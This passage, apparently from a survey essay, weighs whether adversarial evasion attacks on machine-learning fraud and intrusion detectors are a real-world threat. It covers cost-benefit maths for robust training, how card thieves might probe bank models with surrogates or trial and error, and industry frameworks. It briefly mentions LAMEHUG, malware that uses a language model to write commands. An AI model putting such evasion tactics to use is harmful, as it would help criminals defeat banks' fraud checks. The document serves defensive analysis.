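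Researchers who study network intrusion detectors, which search network traffic for signs of an attack, have reached similar conclusions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when the model keeps changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot normally query these detectors, and that their features are too closely linked for an attacker to change them freely. It also says there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade such a detector, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this, so it does not show that anyone has looked for such evidence since.

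Raff and colleagues ask instead whether a defence is worth its cost. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning a model trained to resist attacks, which is usually less accurate on normal inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as about anything else. Leaving out the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

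cₐ × p × (A − z) > cₙ × (1 − p) × z

The left side is the saving from attacks that now fail, and the right side is the cost of the extra ordinary errors. If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition becomes z < A × p. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Robust training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against it for now.

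A larger loss of accuracy is acceptable when a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary error. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is an attack and that each successful attack costs as much as 100 ordinary errors. Out of a million payments, the robust model would stop about 860 of the 1,000 attacks, which would save as much as avoiding 86,000 ordinary errors. It would therefore be worthwhile if it lost less than 8.6 points of accuracy. If attacks and errors cost the same, the limit would be less than 0.1 points. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because many of the adversarially trained models in the experiments above still failed against attacks.

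Raff and colleagues accept that finance is an exception. They think banks should care about robust models because a successful attack pays so well, and governments should care because hostile states have enormous resources for attacks. They rate black-box evasion as "realistic" in general and only white-box evasion as "impractical". Their main evidence that such attacks are less dangerous than they look is a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

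They prefer defences outside the model wherever possible. A company can make users register before they get predictions, add fixed rules, retrain often so that a prepared attack goes out of date, and have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. They suggest that the Chinese tax office could have asked people to register in person and given them a cryptographic key for signing invoices.

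### Replies to the sceptics

Criminals may be able to fool a model without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. The procedure is much the same as in a gradient-based attack, but the attacker has less guidance on where to look and so probably needs more attempts. Carminati and colleagues' attack on bank fraud detectors did not use gradients either.

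Evasion may also go unnoticed. When a customer reports a fraudulent payment that the detector approved, the bank learns that the detector was wrong, but not whether the thief chose the amount with a surrogate model, by trial and error or by luck. In the phishing case, researchers could see that someone had edited the logos, but a payment of 180 euros has no visible sign of manipulation.

The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend would help only to a degree. If a bank checked 3,000 approved payments and found no attack, it could be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.1% of approved payments. If it approved a million payments a day, hundreds of them could still be attacks.

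*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) cites an industry estimate that payment fraud cost $9.84 billion worldwide in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020. The estimate does not divide these losses by method, so it does not show how many computed adversarial attacks they include, if any.

Another reply is that companies have little reason to publish their failures. Lunghi and colleagues write that confidentiality makes it hard for fraud researchers even to share results. Known cases can also take a long time to appear in the public catalogues. The phishing case dates from December 2022, and the researchers published it long before MITRE added it to ATLAS in September 2025. MITRE now has a Fight Fraud Framework too, which Cunningham (2026) describes as a model of fraudsters' tactics and techniques. It could give banks a common way to record how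 a fraud got past their checks.

This reply explains why the record might be incomplete, but it doesn't show whether hidden attacks are common or even exist. In at least one case that supports the sceptics, researchers searched a real system's logs for adversarial examples and found only ones made by hand.

A newer argument is that AI agents reduce the skill an attacker needs, and there is some indirect evidence for it. ARMOR++ uses a language model to choose and combine attacks on deepfake detectors. ATLAS describes LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write the commands it runs on an infected computer. Ukrainian authorities reported LAMEHUG in 2025, and it has been linked to a Russian state-backed group. Both examples show that people are automating parts of an attack that once needed an expert, though neither involves an attack on a bank's model.

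Skill may not have been the main obstacle, though. Free research libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox have long offered ready-made gradient attacks. An agent can write the code for a surrogate model, but the attacker still needs labelled payments to train it and stolen cards or accounts to carry out the attack. Agents might help more with trial and error, which they could run against many services at once wherever a failed attempt loses the attacker little.

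### How a working fraud system differs from a test model

Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom works for the payment company Worldline, explain why attacks on image classifiers are a poor guide to card fraud. In a typical test, the model is fixed, and the attacker can query it freely and gets each answer immediately. A card thief, however, risks losing a card with every query, and automatic checks also block cards used too many times in a short period.

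The answers an attacker gets are also less reliable, because human investigators may examine a payment after the model has scored it and block the card later. Suppose a thief tries 20 cards, the bank approves 12 of the payments, and investigators block five of those 12 cards over the next few days. A surrogate model trained on the initial approvals and refusals would treat all 12 payments as undetected, though investigators caught five. The thief could wait for the final results, but by then the bank may have changed its model.

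What the thief learns from one card may not apply to the next, because each card has its own history. A payment of 300 euros may be normal for one customer and suspicious for another.

Banks retrain their detectors because customers' habits change. Researchers who study attacks often assume that the attacker can work fast enough that these changes do not matter. Lunghi and colleagues doubt this for card fraud, where the limited supply of cards and delayed feedback slow the attacker down. But more frequent retraining made little difference in simulations by Paladini and colleagues. It can even help an attacker whose fraudulent payments have entered the training data, because the most recent payments may strongly influence the new model.

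All these obstacles shrink as the supply of cards grows. With enough cards, a thief could use each one once and learn about the model before it changed. FRAUD-RLA, which learns from accepted and refused payments, depends on such a supply. Lunghi and colleagues leave open how many cards an attacker would need to be a realistic threat. They warn that a bank that underestimates the threat may have no defences against a new attack, while one that overestimates it may accept a less accurate model that misses ordinary frauds and refuses honest customers.

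### What official and industry bodies say

Financial companies share information about cyber threats through an organisation called FS-ISAC. Its *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) builds partly on NIST's taxonomy of attacks but concentrates on generative AI threats such as prompt injection, data leaks and deepfakes. The report gives less attention to white-box threats than to black-box and partly informed ones, which fits the view of Raff and colleagues that an attacker with full access usually has easier options. It also states that attackers have already targeted both generative and traditional AI, but gives no example.

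The recent attacks that MITRE cites also suggest that attackers use methods other than perturbations. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk listed by NIST, Liaghati (2025) presented examples of malicious attacks, including some on the systems that host AI models rather than on the models themselves.
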